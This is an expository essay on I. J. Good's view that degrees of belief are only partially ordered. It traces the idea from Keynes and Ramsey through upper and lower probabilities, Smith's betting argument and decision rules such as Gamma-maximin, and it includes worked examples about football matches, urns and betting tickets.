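# I. J. Good on partially ordered probabilities and imprecise degrees of belief

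## Why Good held that not all degrees of belief can be ranked

Irving John (I. J.) Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician and philosopher of probability. From 1950 on, he held that a person often cannot say which of two propositions is more probable, and that a theory of rational belief should allow for this. He worked in the Bayesian tradition, which treats probability as a measure of belief, but rejected its usual assumption that every belief has an exact strength.

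A degree of belief, or subjective probability, is how strongly a person believes a proposition. Bayesians hold that a reasonable person's degrees of belief obey the axioms of probability. Under these axioms, no probability is below zero, and a proposition that is certain has probability one. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The probability of A and B together is the probability of A times the probability of B given A. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising beliefs as evidence arrives, follows from this product rule.

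Degrees of belief also guide choice. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a ticket costs £4 and pays £10 if it rains tomorrow, and let money stand in for utility. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.5 expects to gain £1 and should buy. This calculation requires a numerical probability, and standard Bayesian theory assumes that there is exactly one for each proposition, called a sharp probability. Suppes (1974) writes in *The Measurement of Belief* that almost everyone who has thought about measuring beliefs in this way admits to some unease at "always asking for the next decimal of accuracy".

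### Total and partial orders

Sharp probabilities put all propositions in a total order, which means that of any two, either one is more probable or they are equally probable. A partial order leaves some pairs unranked. For example, the relation "is an ancestor of" ranks a grandmother above her granddaughter but does not rank two cousins against each other, and that does not make the cousins equal.

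Good's position depends on the difference between being unable to rank two probabilities and judging them equal. Suppose a person cannot say whether a candidate's victory is more probable than drawing a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 50 of them red. If the person judged the two equally probable, replacing a white ball with a red one would make the draw seem more probable. If the person still cannot say which is more probable, they did not judge the two equal to begin with.

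The lower and upper probabilities of a proposition are the lowest and highest values that a person's judgements allow. If someone says only that the chance of rain is at least 0.3 and at most 0.6, those are the lower and upper probabilities of rain, and the expected gain on the £4 ticket ranges from a loss of £1 to a profit of £2. The set of probabilities, also called a credal set, contains every sharp probability function that agrees with the person's judgements, here every function that gives rain a value from 0.3 to 0.6. One proposition is more probable than another for this person if every function in the set gives it the higher value.

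The set of probability functions can contain more information than the upper and lower bounds. For example, rain might have the range 0.3 to 0.6, and rain with thunder the range 0.1 to 0.4. These ranges overlap, but no function in the set makes rain with thunder more probable than rain, because rain with thunder entails rain.

### From Bletchley Park to the 1950 book

Good trained as a pure mathematician at Cambridge. In May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, to work as a statistician under Alan Turing on the German naval Enigma cipher. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) traces Good's lifelong Bayesian philosophy to Turing. Good's own recollection complicates this slightly. When Banks asked him in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (1996) whether he became a Bayesian at Bletchley, he answered that he had already read John Maynard Keynes on probability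 and some of the work of the Bayesian geophysicist Harold Jeffreys.

Good certainly learned a way to weigh evidence from Turing. Evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The weight of evidence is the logarithm of this factor, so the weights of successive pieces of evidence add up. In *Weight of Evidence*, a 1983 survey lecture, Good uses the example of a die that is either fair or loaded to show a six one time in three. Each six doubles the odds that the die is loaded, and any other result multiplies them by 4/5.

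Turing's unit was the deciban, ten times the logarithm to base 10, so a six is worth about 3 decibans and any other throw about −1. Good thought that a deciban, a factor of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive, much as a decibel is about the smallest difference in loudness that people can hear. If he was right, a person who starts at even odds can barely tell a probability of 0.50 from one of 0.56. He gave no experiment to support the figure, but it shows how coarse he thought unaided judgement was.

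After the war Good taught at Manchester, returned to secret government work, and in 1967 moved to Virginia Polytechnic Institute, where he spent the rest of his career. He finished *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* in 1948. Cambridge University Press declined it, and the London publisher Charles Griffin published it in 1950. Cox (2013), in *Good, Irving John [Jack]* calls it his most important publication, though too far from the statistical mainstream for others to absorb easily at the time. Good (2003), in *The Accumulation of Imprecise Weights of Evidence*, highlighted the book's "black box" theory, in which judgements go into the probability calculus and conclusions come out, and its emphasis on subjective probabilities being only partially ordered. He added that at the time he had not heard of Bruno de Finetti, the Italian founder of a subjective theory with sharp values.

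### Why the gaps remain

Good's case starts from the observation that people can compare some probabilities but not others. Most people will readily say that rain in Manchester on a given November day is more probable than a six on one throw of a fair die, but many will be unable to say whether rain that day is more probable than the next British prime minister having studied law.

The axioms of probability do not provide a complete ranking. Suppose exactly one of three candidates, Ames, Brook and Clay, will win an election, and a voter judges only that Ames is more likely to win than Brook. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are consistent with both the axioms and this judgement, and so are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. These two assignments rank Brook and Clay in opposite orders, so neither the axioms nor the voter's judgement determines which of them is more likely to win. The axioms do imply that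 Brook's probability is below one half, because Brook is less likely to win than Ames and they cannot both win, but they do not give its exact value.

Leonard Savage, whose *Foundations of Statistics* (1954) made de Finetti's work known to English readers, derived exact probabilities from a person's preferences, but he assumed that the person can compare any two options. Good doubted this assumption, which is called completeness. What I Just Read's *Good Thinking* (2025), a reader's notes on Good's collected papers, *Good Thinking* (1983), quotes him as finding it more justifiable to be dogmatic about the axioms than to insist "that probabilities can be sharply judged".

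A forced choice does not by itself establish that a person ranks two chances. Defenders of sharp values argue that if the voter must take the same prize on either Brook or Clay, the choice reveals which the voter thinks more likely. But people can also choose when they have no view. Suppose the voter picks Brook, would have been just as content with Clay, and stays just as content with either after the prize on Clay goes up by a penny. A voter who thought the two chances exactly equal would now want Clay. One who thought Brook even slightly more likely should not have been content with Clay in the first place, unless the difference was too small to notice. Forced choices do show that a theory that allows gaps in the ranking needs some account of how to act, which the theory with sharp values already has.

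### Keynes, Koopman and Ramsey

Good credited Keynes with seeing such gaps before him, and Keynes had himself cited earlier writers in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes thought of probability as a logical relation between evidence and conclusion, and he maintained that for some pairs of probabilities "no comparison of magnitude is possible". He held that for other pairs one can say which is greater but not by how much, and that a numerical comparison makes sense only in a very special type of case.

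He drew a diagram of this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* reproduces. Point O stands for impossibility and point I for certainty. A straight line joins them, and A, a probability with a numerical value, lies on it. Several curved paths also run from O to I, and probabilities without numbers lie on these. If two points are on the same path, the one nearer to I is more probable. W is more probable than V, for example, because it is further along the same path. X and Y lie on different paths that cross at W. Both are more probable than W, but neither is more probable than the other. A short line also joins V to A, so a probability without a number can sometimes be compared with one that has a number.

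Zappia, in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, argues that Keynes's non-numerical probabilities make it possible to treat people as if they had interval-valued probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia is more cautious about this reading, since Keynes was describing relations between propositions and not the strength of anyone's belief. In 1940 the mathematician B. O. Koopman gave axioms for comparisons of the form "A given H is no more probable than B given K". He did not require every pair to be comparable, and he derived upper and lower numerical values from the comparisons.

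The philosopher Frank Ramsey attacked the other half of Keynes's theory. In *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, he doubted that Keynes's logical relations existed and replaced them with the degrees of belief of actual people, which he proposed to measure through their choices between bets. Good described his own position as "a compromise between the views of Keynes and Ramsey", and *What I Just Read* quotes his two-part explanation from the introduction to *Good Thinking*. The first part, which follows Ramsey, is that people can measure physical probabilities, if any exist, only with the help of subjective ones. The second, which follows Keynes, is that people cannot always judge which of two subjective probabilities is greater.

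Keynes held that two probabilities may have no order. Good's compromise turns this into a claim about a person's judgement, and leaves open whether there is an order that the person has failed to see.

### Steak, chicken and lobster

Good notes that partially ordered probabilities obey some obvious rules of transitivity, so if A is more probable than B, and B than C, then A is more probable than C. The relation "not noticeably better than" is not transitive, as an example he first published with T. N. Tideman in 1981 shows. A diner may find steak not noticeably better than chicken, and chicken not noticeably better than lobster, yet find steak clearly better than lobster. Good says it then follows by logic, though not by direct perception, that steak is better than chicken.

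The diner could not taste a difference between steak and chicken, so it is easy to miss that the diner can still infer one by comparing both with lobster. Steak is noticeably better than lobster and chicken is not, so steak must have something that chicken lacks.

The reasoning becomes exact if each meal has a value, *s*, *c* and *l*, and the diner notices a difference only when it exceeds some threshold *t*. Then *s* − *l* is greater than *t*, while *c* − *l* is at most *t*. Subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that *s* − *c* is greater than zero. Since *s* − *c* is at most *t*, the same step shows that *c* − *l* is also greater than zero, a result Good does not mention. All three meals can therefore be ranked, although the diner noticed a difference between only one pair.

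Good says that a similar comment applies to probabilities. For example, three propositions might have log-odds of 1.2, 0.6 and 0 decibans, or probabilities of about 0.57, 0.53 and 0.50. A person who notices only differences of a deciban or more will see no difference between adjacent propositions but will rank the first above the third. The person can work out the whole order from that pattern.

This removes some gaps, but not all, because the subtraction requires the same threshold in every comparison. Suppose two urns hold 100 balls each, 40 of them red in the first and 60 in the second. A person can see that red is more probable from the second urn, but cannot rank either draw against the victory of a candidate in a foreign election about whom they know almost nothing. The argument about the meals would place the candidate's chances between 0.4 and 0.6, which is unwarranted because the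 person has no grounds for ruling out 0.2 or 0.8. The person can detect much smaller differences in probability between the two urns than between an urn and the election. Further comparisons of the same sort will not close a gap that comes from this kind of ignorance rather than from a small difference that escaped notice.

### Good's place among Bayesians

In a letter to *The American Statistician*, *46656 Varieties of Bayesians* (1971), Good classified Bayesians by eleven questions on which they differ. Four of the questions have two possible answers, six have three and one has four, which makes 46,656 combinations. He noted that this was more than the number of professional statisticians, so some categories had to be empty.

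The third question concerns "precision of judgments", and the answers are:

- (a) judgements are sharp;
- (b) judgements rest on inequalities, and so are partially ordered;
- (c) judgements are partially ordered, but one often assumes sharp values for simplicity.

Good chose (c). He based this answer on his view that a rational person takes into account the time and effort of thinking, which he called Type II rationality. In answering the eighth question, he stayed a little closer to Keynes than the compromise with Ramsey might suggest. He thought it "mentally healthy" to regard one's subjective probabilities as estimates of logical ones, without being sure that logical ones exist.

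In the 1983 lecture, Good wrote that he believed partially ordered probabilities to be more fundamental than sharp ones, and that he had said so in about fifty publications. He still used sharp values throughout the lecture because the general treatment would have been somewhat less clear. He asked only that any such generalisation reduce to the ordinary results when the intervals shrink to zero width.

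Someone who, for convenience, replaces the range 0.3 to 0.6 for rain with its midpoint, 0.45, has ranked rain below heads on a fair coin, although the original judgements did not rank the two. If a decision depends on that comparison, it depends on the choice of the midpoint. Good's principles of rationality include a partial safeguard, which is to state which judgements one has used and which parts of the argument depend on them. *What I Just Read* also records this principle. By that standard, a person who uses the midpoint should declare it as an extra judgement.

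## How comparative judgements yield upper and lower probabilities

Good's black box theory explains how someone who can only compare probabilities can reach numerical conclusions. The person starts with judgements, for example that rain tomorrow is at least as probable as heads on a fair coin. These go into the "black box", the abstract calculus of probability, whose axioms combine with them to yield further comparisons, which Good called discernments. All the person's judgements at a given time make up the body of beliefs.

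The person then examines each discernment and, if it seems reasonable, adds it to the body of beliefs, where it can serve as a new input. If it conflicts with another belief, the person must revise at least one judgement. According to *What I Just Read*, Good's papers give the theory two purposes, to enlarge the body of beliefs and to find inconsistencies in it. Good thought nobody could ever finish this work. For him, the box that does the calculation could be outside the person, "used like a tame mathematician", or partly inside the person's head.

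Good divided a theory of probability into axioms, rules of application and suggestions. The axioms govern the calculation. The rules connect the calculation to judgements, so someone who judges E at least as probable as F enters the inequality P(E) ≥ P(F). Good complained that some theorists leave out the rules, and that only people with long experience can then understand their theories.

The suggestions are devices for arriving at judgements, and there can be any number of them. One is to imagine the result of an experiment and work backwards. In Good's example of the die that may be loaded, each six doubles the odds that it is. Someone who cannot say how probable it is that the die is loaded might still judge that it would take between eight and twelve sixes in a row to bring them to even odds. The current odds must then lie between 1 to 4,096 and 1 to 256.

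### Three comparisons about a football match

In *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability* (1999), the statistician Peter Walley gives an example that starts without any numerical probabilities. A football match can end in a home win (A), a draw (B) or a home loss (C). A supporter judges that A is at least as probable as B, that B is at least as probable as C, and that A is no more probable than not.

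Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the three probabilities, which must add up to 1. The bounds follow in a few steps:

- *a* is the largest of the three, or equal largest, so it is at least 1/3. The third judgement limits it to 1/2.
- *b* is no larger than *a*, so it is at most 1/2. Since *a* is at most 1/2, *b* and *c* together come to at least 1/2, and *b* is at least half of that, or 1/4.
- *c* is the smallest, or equal smallest, so it is at most 1/3. It can be zero, because A and B may have probability 1/2 each.

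The probability functions that satisfy all three judgements form a triangle. Every function in it is a weighted average of the three corners, so the lowest and highest probabilities of any event occur at corners.

| | A (win) | B (draw) | C (loss) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First corner | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second corner | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Third corner | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Lower probability | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
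| Upper probability | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

The supporter's judgements do not rank a draw against picking a red ball from an urn of 100 balls, 40 of them red. At the first corner the draw is more probable than the red ball, and at the third it is less probable. If only 20 of the balls were red, the judgements would rank the draw above picking a red ball.

That last comparison is a discernment, and the supporter may disagree with it. Suppose they feel sure that a draw is less probable than a red ball from the urn with 20. A loss would then also have a probability below 0.2, which would leave more than 0.6 for a win, although the supporter judged a win no more probable than not. No probability function satisfies all four judgements. The axioms show that the judgements conflict but do not determine which one the supporter should give up.

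A fourth judgement that is consistent with the others narrows the bounds. If the supporter judges a draw no more probable than a red ball from an urn with 30 red balls, the range for a draw becomes 0.25 to 0.3. The range for a win becomes 0.4 to 0.5 and the range for a loss 0.2 to 0.3, even though the new judgement was only about a draw.

Evidence can also go into the box. Walley imagines seeing unhappy spectators leave the ground, which is half as probable after a home win as after either other result. This halves the odds of a win, a weight of evidence of about −3 decibans. The odds previously ranged from 1 to 2 up to evens. They now range from 1 to 4 up to 1 to 2, so the probability of a win lies between 1/5 and 1/3. The same calculation gives a draw a probability between 1/3 and 2/3. The supporter, who initially judged a win at least as probable as a draw, should now judge a draw at least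 as probable as a win.

### The measure of a non-measurable set

Good set out axioms for such bounds in "Subjective probability as the measure of a non-measurable set", which appeared in 1962 in the proceedings of a 1960 congress. The title comes from measure theory, the branch of mathematics that assigns sizes to sets. Lengths, areas and probabilities are all measures, and for each, the size of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their sizes. A set is non-measurable under a given measure if that measure assigns it no size.

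Mathematicians can still put bounds on the size of such a set. Its inner measure is the size of the largest measurable set that fits inside it, and its outer measure is the size of the smallest measurable set that contains it. (With infinitely many sets there may be no largest or smallest one, and limits take their place.)

Suppose someone knows only that a die has a probability of 1/3 of landing in each of the pairs {1,2}, {3,4} and {5,6}. Only these pairs and their combinations are measurable. The event {1,2,3} is not measurable, but it contains {1,2}, which has probability 1/3, and lies inside {1,2,3,4}, which has probability 2/3. Its inner measure is therefore 1/3 and its outer measure 2/3. Rolling an odd number, {1,3,5}, contains none of the pairs and overlaps all of them, so its bounds are 0 and 1.

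The set of probability functions gives the same bounds. Each function divides each pair's probability of 1/3 between its two faces, and any division is allowed. Face 3 can therefore have any probability from 0 to 1/3, so the probability of {1,2,3} lies between 1/3 and 2/3.

The football example shows that Good's theory covers more than his title suggests. None of the three outcomes, and no combination of two of them, has an exact probability. Only the certain and impossible events are measurable, so inner and outer measure would bound the probability of each outcome only between 0 and 1. The narrower bounds come from comparisons between events whose probabilities are all inexact.

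### The laws that the bounds obey

Unlike sharp probabilities, upper and lower probabilities are not additive, but they do obey other laws. For example, the upper probability of E is 1 minus the lower probability of not-E. A win has an upper probability of 1/2, so "no win" has a lower probability of 1/2. A loss has an upper probability of 1/3, so "no loss" has a lower probability of 2/3, which occurs at the third corner.

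For two events that cannot both happen, the lower probabilities add up to no more than the lower probability that one or the other happens, and the upper probabilities add up to no less than its upper probability. *The Measurement of Belief* gives the full chain of inequalities, which corresponds to Good's axiom D3:

lower(E) + lower(F) ≤ lower(E or F) ≤ lower(E) + upper(F) ≤ upper(E or F) ≤ upper(E) + upper(F)

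For a win and a loss, the five values are 1/3, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. The first two differ because a win is least probable at the third corner and a loss at the first, so no single probability function gives both outcomes their lowest values.

Good's axiom D2 corresponds to the requirement that a lower probability is never negative. He stated his axioms for conditional probabilities, but the versions here leave out the condition. Suppes listed the law that lower(E) + upper(not-E) = 1 as a separate property until Mario Zanotti pointed out that it follows from the chain of inequalities. If F is not-E, then "E or F" is certain, so its lower and upper probabilities are both 1. The middle term, lower(E) + upper(not-E), lies between them, so it must also equal 1.

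Good suspected that a stronger law did not follow from his axioms. It applies to any two events, including events that can happen together, and requires that

lower(E or F) + lower(E and F) ≥ lower(E) + lower(F).

An example of Walley's supports him. Two coin tosses each have probability 1/2 of heads, but the second may depend on the first in any way. The lower probability of at least one head is 1/2, reached when the results always match, and the lower probability of two heads is 0, reached when they are always opposite. The left side of the inequality is therefore 1/2 and the right side is 1. Since these bounds come from an ordinary set of probabilities, the stronger law cannot be a general law of upper and lower probability. Inner measures always obey it, so they are only a special case of lower probabilities.

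The chain of inequalities is not a complete test either. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern notes in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty* that some pairs of functions satisfy it although no set of probabilities has them as its bounds. The complete condition, which Anger and Lembcke proved in 1985, is based on how many times a collection of events covers each outcome. For example, "win or draw" and "win or loss" cover a win twice and the other results once. Under any sharp probability function, their probabilities add up to 1 plus the probability of a win, so their lower probabilities can add up to at most 1 plus the lower probability of a win. Here the sum is 7/6 and the limit is 4/3. The condition sets a corresponding limit for every collection that covers the outcomes in some event a fixed number of times more than it covers the rest.

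### Smith's derivation from betting

Good took the axioms of sharp probability as given inside the black box, which leaves open why someone without sharp degrees of belief should obey the resulting laws. Cedric A. B. Smith, a statistician at the Galton Laboratory in London, gave a reason based on bets. Good recalled in 2003 that Smith had worked independently at the same time, and had used arguments like Savage's for sharp probabilities to show that the black box theory was self-consistent. Good dated the work to 1965, but Smith's paper, *Consistency in Statistical Inference and Decision*, appeared in 1961.

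De Finetti had assumed that anyone who refuses to buy a bet at a given price would sell it at that price. Smith questioned this and let the buying and selling prices differ, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix* explains. If a ticket pays £1 when the home team wins, the most the supporter would pay for it is their lower probability of a win, and the least they would sell it for is their upper probability. With bounds of 1/3 and 1/2, they would buy at 30p and sell at 55p, but at 40p they might do neither. Halpern compares this to the gap between bid and ask prices on a stock market.

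The laws follow from comparing bets. Buying a ticket on "no win" for 40p leaves the supporter 60p up if the team fails to win and 40p down if it wins. Selling a ticket on a win for 60p has the same results. The lowest selling price for a win must therefore be £1 minus the highest buying price for "no win", which is the law about E and not-E. Similarly, a ticket on a win plus a ticket on a loss pays the same as one ticket on "win or loss". Someone who would pay 30p for the first and 10p for the second should therefore be willing to pay at least 40p for the combined ticket.

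Prices that break the rules can guarantee a loss. If the supporter would pay 40p for a ticket on a win, 40p for one on a draw and 30p for one on a defeat, someone can sell them all three for £1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay £1, so the supporter loses 10p whatever the result.

In general, buying prices are consistent if and only if they are the lowest values given by some set of probability functions. Smith therefore arrives at the same structure as Good without first assuming sharp probabilities. He does assume that each extra pound is worth the same to the person, and that someone who accepts two bets separately will also accept them together. Both assumptions are more plausible for small stakes than for large ones.

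Smith remained unsure how far actual beliefs have this structure. In the discussion printed with *The Measurement of Belief*, he called Savage's consistent decision-maker an ideal that people should usually aim for. But he doubted that real people's attitudes fit a numerical scale, and asked whether they even have an order.

### What intervals leave out

In the introduction to *Good Thinking*, Good wrote that partially ordered probabilities come "to the same" as upper and lower ones. The football example casts doubt on this. The ranges for a win and a draw overlap, as did those for rain and rain with thunder, but the supporter's ranking comes from judgement rather than logic.

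Suppose the supporter keeps only the ranges for the three outcomes, not the comparisons behind them. Walley shows that the ranges allow a larger set of probabilities, with two further corners at (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (5/12, 1/4, 1/3). The first makes a draw more probable than a win, so the ranges alone do not preserve the original ranking.

This loss can affect decisions. For example, a bet that gains £1 on a win and loses £1 on a draw has an expected value of at least zero under the original judgements, but the ranges alone allow an expected loss of about 17p. If the supporter learns that the team did not lose, the lower probability of a win is 1/2 under the original judgements but only 2/5 under the ranges alone.

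Halpern gives a more extreme case. One bag of 100 marbles contains at most 50 blue and at most 50 yellow marbles, and the rest are red. Another bag of 100 contains equal numbers of blue and yellow, and the rest are red. Every event has the same upper and lower probabilities for both bags, with blue ranging from 0 to 1/2. But if someone draws a marble and learns that it is not red, the probability that it is blue is exactly 1/2 for the second bag and can be anything from 0 to 1 for the first.

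Good has a partial reply, because his axioms covered conditional probabilities. Judging a win at least as probable as a draw means giving a win a lower probability of at least 1/2, given that one of the two happens, so recording this bound preserves the ranking. The same method works for any two propositions, because only the cases in which exactly one is true affect the comparison. If Good's intervals include conditional ones, his remark holds for comparisons of this kind.

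Upper and lower probabilities do not fully capture judgements about bets with several different payoffs. Suppose someone judges only that a bet which gains £3 on a win, loses £1 on a draw and loses £2 on a defeat has an expected value of at least zero. The tightest bounds that follow from this judgement, including those on conditional probabilities, still allow probabilities of 0.3 for a win, 0.3 for a draw and 0.4 for a defeat, which give the bet an expected loss of 20p.

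Intervals can also arise when the ordering is complete. In the main system of *The Measurement of Belief*, a person can rank every event against every other, and the intervals arise because the measuring scale is coarse. Three tosses of a fair coin give eight equally probable sequences. If rain ranks above any three of them together and below any four, its lower and upper probabilities are 3/8 and 1/2. A train strike could have the same bounds and still rank below rain.

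Walley adds that bounds may contain all the relevant information at first but not after new evidence. In his coin example, the bounds completely determine the set of probabilities until someone learns that at least one toss came up heads. Every function in the updated set makes "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" equally probable, but the updated bounds allow either to be more probable.

His first remedy is to record the lowest expected value of every bet, called its lower prevision, as well as the lower probability of every event. The judgement that a win is at least as probable as a draw becomes a lower prevision of at least zero for the bet that gains £1 on a win and loses £1 on a draw. Lower previsions preserve all the information in a set of probabilities, provided that the set includes its boundary and all weighted averages of its members.

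Lower previsions cannot always distinguish "more probable" from "at least as probable". If a win is strictly more probable than a draw but the difference can be arbitrarily small, the lower prevision is still zero. Lower previsions also may not determine what to believe after an event whose lower probability was zero. In the coin example, two matching results are such an event, because one corner of the set gives them probability zero.

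To close these gaps, Walley recommends recording directly which bets a person finds desirable or, equivalently, which bets they prefer to others. His most general model is therefore a partial order like Good's, but it ranks bets rather than propositions. Good had allowed for such inputs in his "deluxe" black boxes, which also accept comparisons of utilities.

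## How to choose when expected utilities overlap

A set of probability functions gives each option a range of expected utilities, with one value for each function. For someone who puts the probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, the £4 ticket that pays £10 if it rains is worth between −£1 and £2, while not buying is worth zero. Buying therefore has the higher expected utility under some functions in the set, and refusing has the higher under others. One option is better than another for this person only if it has the higher expected utility under every function, so options are only partially ordered, just as propositions are.

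Two options can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges of expected utility overlap. At £3.90 the same ticket's expected utility ranges from −90p to £2.10, which overlaps heavily with the range at £4, but the cheaper ticket is 10p better under every probability function. Neither ticket ranks above or below buying nothing, so the discount does not settle whether to buy, just as an extra penny on Clay did not settle the voter's choice.

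### Good's generalisation of Wald

Good took up the problem of choice in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture he gave to the Royal Statistical Society in September 1951 and published in 1952. In one part, he suggested encouraging accurate probability estimates by paying forecasters according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to what then happened. A forecaster with a sharp degree of belief expects to earn most by stating it honestly.

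The last part summarises and generalises the decision theory of the statistician Abraham Wald. Wald's minimax rule needs no probabilities for the possible states of the world. It picks the option whose greatest expected loss in any state is smallest. The rule therefore ignores anything a person knows about how probable those states are. Even someone who gives rain a probability of at least 0.9 would have to refuse the £4 ticket, because it loses £4 if the day is dry.

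Stated in terms of gains, Good's generalisation is to choose the option whose lowest expected utility is highest across the probability functions that a person's judgements leave open. The rule is now called Gamma-maximin, where Gamma stands for this set of functions. It reduces to Wald's rule if the judgements exclude nothing, and to ordinary maximisation of expected utility if they leave a single function. If the person judges the probability of rain to be at least 0.9, the ticket has an expected gain of at least £5, so the person buys it.

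Writers commonly credit Gamma-maximin to the American statistician Herbert Robbins (1951) and to Good (1952). Robbins came first, since his paper is in the proceedings of a symposium held in Berkeley in the summer of 1950, more than a year before Good's lecture. Robbins considered statisticians who face many similar decisions at once, whereas Good started from one person's incomplete judgements, so Good's version is closer to the rule that philosophers now debate. But Good usually worked with sharp values instead of using Gamma-maximin.

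### Three tickets

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a different rule, E-admissibility, which allows any option that has the highest expected utility under at least one function in the set. Teddy Seidenfeld compared the two in *A Contrast Between Two Decision Rules* (2004), using an example in which the probability of an event E lies anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. Ticket A pays 1 if E happens, ticket B pays 1 if it does not, and ticket C pays 0.4 for certain.

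| | P(E) = 0.25 | P(E) = 0.5 | P(E) = 0.75 | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Gamma-maximin picks C because its lowest value, 0.4, is higher than the lowest value of A or B. E-admissibility excludes only C, because either A or B is worth at least 0.5 whatever the probability of E, so C is never the best of the three. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues note that both rules exclude an option that is worse than another under every probability function.

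A third rule, maximality, excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability function in the set. It allows C, since C is better than A when E is improbable and better than B when E is probable. Bradley and Steele (2016) write in *Can free evidence be bad?* that maximality and E-admissibility ordinarily coincide when the set of probabilities is closed and convex, meaning that it includes its boundary and all weighted averages of its members. The set here is closed and convex, but the rules still differ. They agree if the person may also toss a fair coin to choose between A and B, because the toss has an expected utility of 0.5 under every function and so is always better than C.

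Gamma-maximin ranks C above both A and B, but ranks a coin toss between A and B above C. This violates the independence axiom of standard decision theory, which requires that if C is better than A, then a given chance of C is better than the same chance of A, with the same alternative otherwise. Under Gamma-maximin, a person who gets ticket A from the toss should then swap it for C, although nothing has made E less probable.

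One argument for Gamma-maximin is that it reproduces preferences that many people show in experiments. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but prefer a bet on "blue or yellow" to one on "red or yellow". No single probability function fits both preferences, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

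Gamma-maximin recommends both choices, because the lowest probability of winning is 1/3 for red and 0 for blue, and 2/3 for "blue or yellow" and 1/3 for "red or yellow". E-admissibility merely allows them. The pattern only weakly supports gamma-maximin as a standard of rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) reports that the pattern is less common in some experiments than people usually assume, and that it may come from a suspicion that whoever offers a bet has rigged it.

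The two rules also give different answers under Good's payment scheme for forecasters. If the probability of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, E-admissibility allows the forecaster to state any value in that range. Gamma-maximin requires the forecaster to state 0.5, because the payment is then the same whether or not it rains, while any other statement has a lower expected payment under some probability function in the set. A forecaster who follows Gamma-maximin would also state 0.5 if the range were 0.1 to 0.9, so others cannot tell from the statement how much the forecaster knows.

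### Good's theorem on free evidence

In his 1967 note *On the Principle of Total Evidence*, Good proved that free evidence never lowers the expected utility of someone with sharp probabilities. Evidence is free in his sense if getting it uses up nothing of value and leaves the options and their payoffs unchanged. Bradley and Steele point out that the name of the murderer is not free evidence for someone about to read a detective novel, because knowing it spoils the book. They also mention earlier versions of the theorem by Ramsey and Savage.

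Their example has two urns, X with ten black marbles and Y with ten white ones, and a fair coin decides which urn a marble will come from. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Without further information, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. Someone who first learns which urn the coin selected will bet if it is X and refuse if it is Y, so their expected gain is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5.

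Weaker evidence is worth less. Suppose X holds eight black marbles and two white, and Y holds two black and eight white. The bet is then worth 2.2 after learning "X" and −0.2 after learning "Y". The person bets only in the first case, so the expected value with learning is 1.1, still more than the 1 expected from betting without it.

The general proof compares two ways of choosing. Let the evidence have possible results *k*, with probabilities P(*k*), and let U(*j*, *k*) be the expected utility of option *j* given result *k*. Someone who learns the result can choose the best option for each result, while someone who does not learn it must choose one option for all of them:

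Σₖ P(*k*) × maxⱼ U(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(*k*) × U(*j*, *k*)

The left side cannot be smaller, because the person who learns can always ignore the result and take the option that looked best beforehand. It is larger if some result with positive probability would make that option worse than another. The theorem concerns expectations before learning. In the example, a person who learns "Y" is worse off than they expected, but learning was still the better policy.

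### Preferring not to know

The theorem fails for Gamma-maximin. Seidenfeld describes someone who prefers an option worth 0.10 to learning the result of a coin toss first and then buying for 0.05 less. Tickets A and B give a case with these figures. Suppose the toss of a fair coin, independent of E, decides whether a buyer gets A or B. Before the toss, this mixed ticket is worth 0.50 under every function and costs 0.40, so buying it is worth 0.10.

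The person may instead see the coin land and then decide whether to buy the ticket for 0.35. If it lands heads, the ticket on offer is A, whose expected value now ranges from 0.25 to 0.75. Subtracting the price gives a range of −0.10 to 0.40, so under Gamma-maximin the person refuses it. If it lands tails, the ticket is B, which has the same range, and the person refuses that too. A person who foresees this knows that waiting will leave them with nothing, so they pay 0.05 more to buy before seeing the coin.

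The cause is dilation, in which new information turns a sharp probability into a range. Before the toss, the mixed ticket's probability of winning is exactly 0.5. After either result, it ranges from 0.25 to 0.75, and the person knows this in advance.

Waiting is best under every function in the set if the person also uses that function to decide on the later purchase. With E at 0.75, for example, they would buy after heads and refuse after tails, which is worth 0.20. With E at 0.25, they would refuse after heads and buy after tails, which is also worth 0.20. Bradley and Steele compare the set to a committee whose members all want the information but know that they will disagree about how to use it. No member can therefore count on the committee to make the later choice that would justify waiting.

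They conclude that a decision theory may permit a person to avoid free evidence but should never require it. Maximality meets this standard. For any function in the set, the choices that have the highest expected utility under that function after each result are among those the rule will permit, so waiting could lead to exactly those choices. By Good's theorem, waiting would then be at least as good as deciding now, according to that function. So no function makes waiting worse under every way the later choices could turn out, and the rule must permit waiting. The same argument works for E-admissibility.

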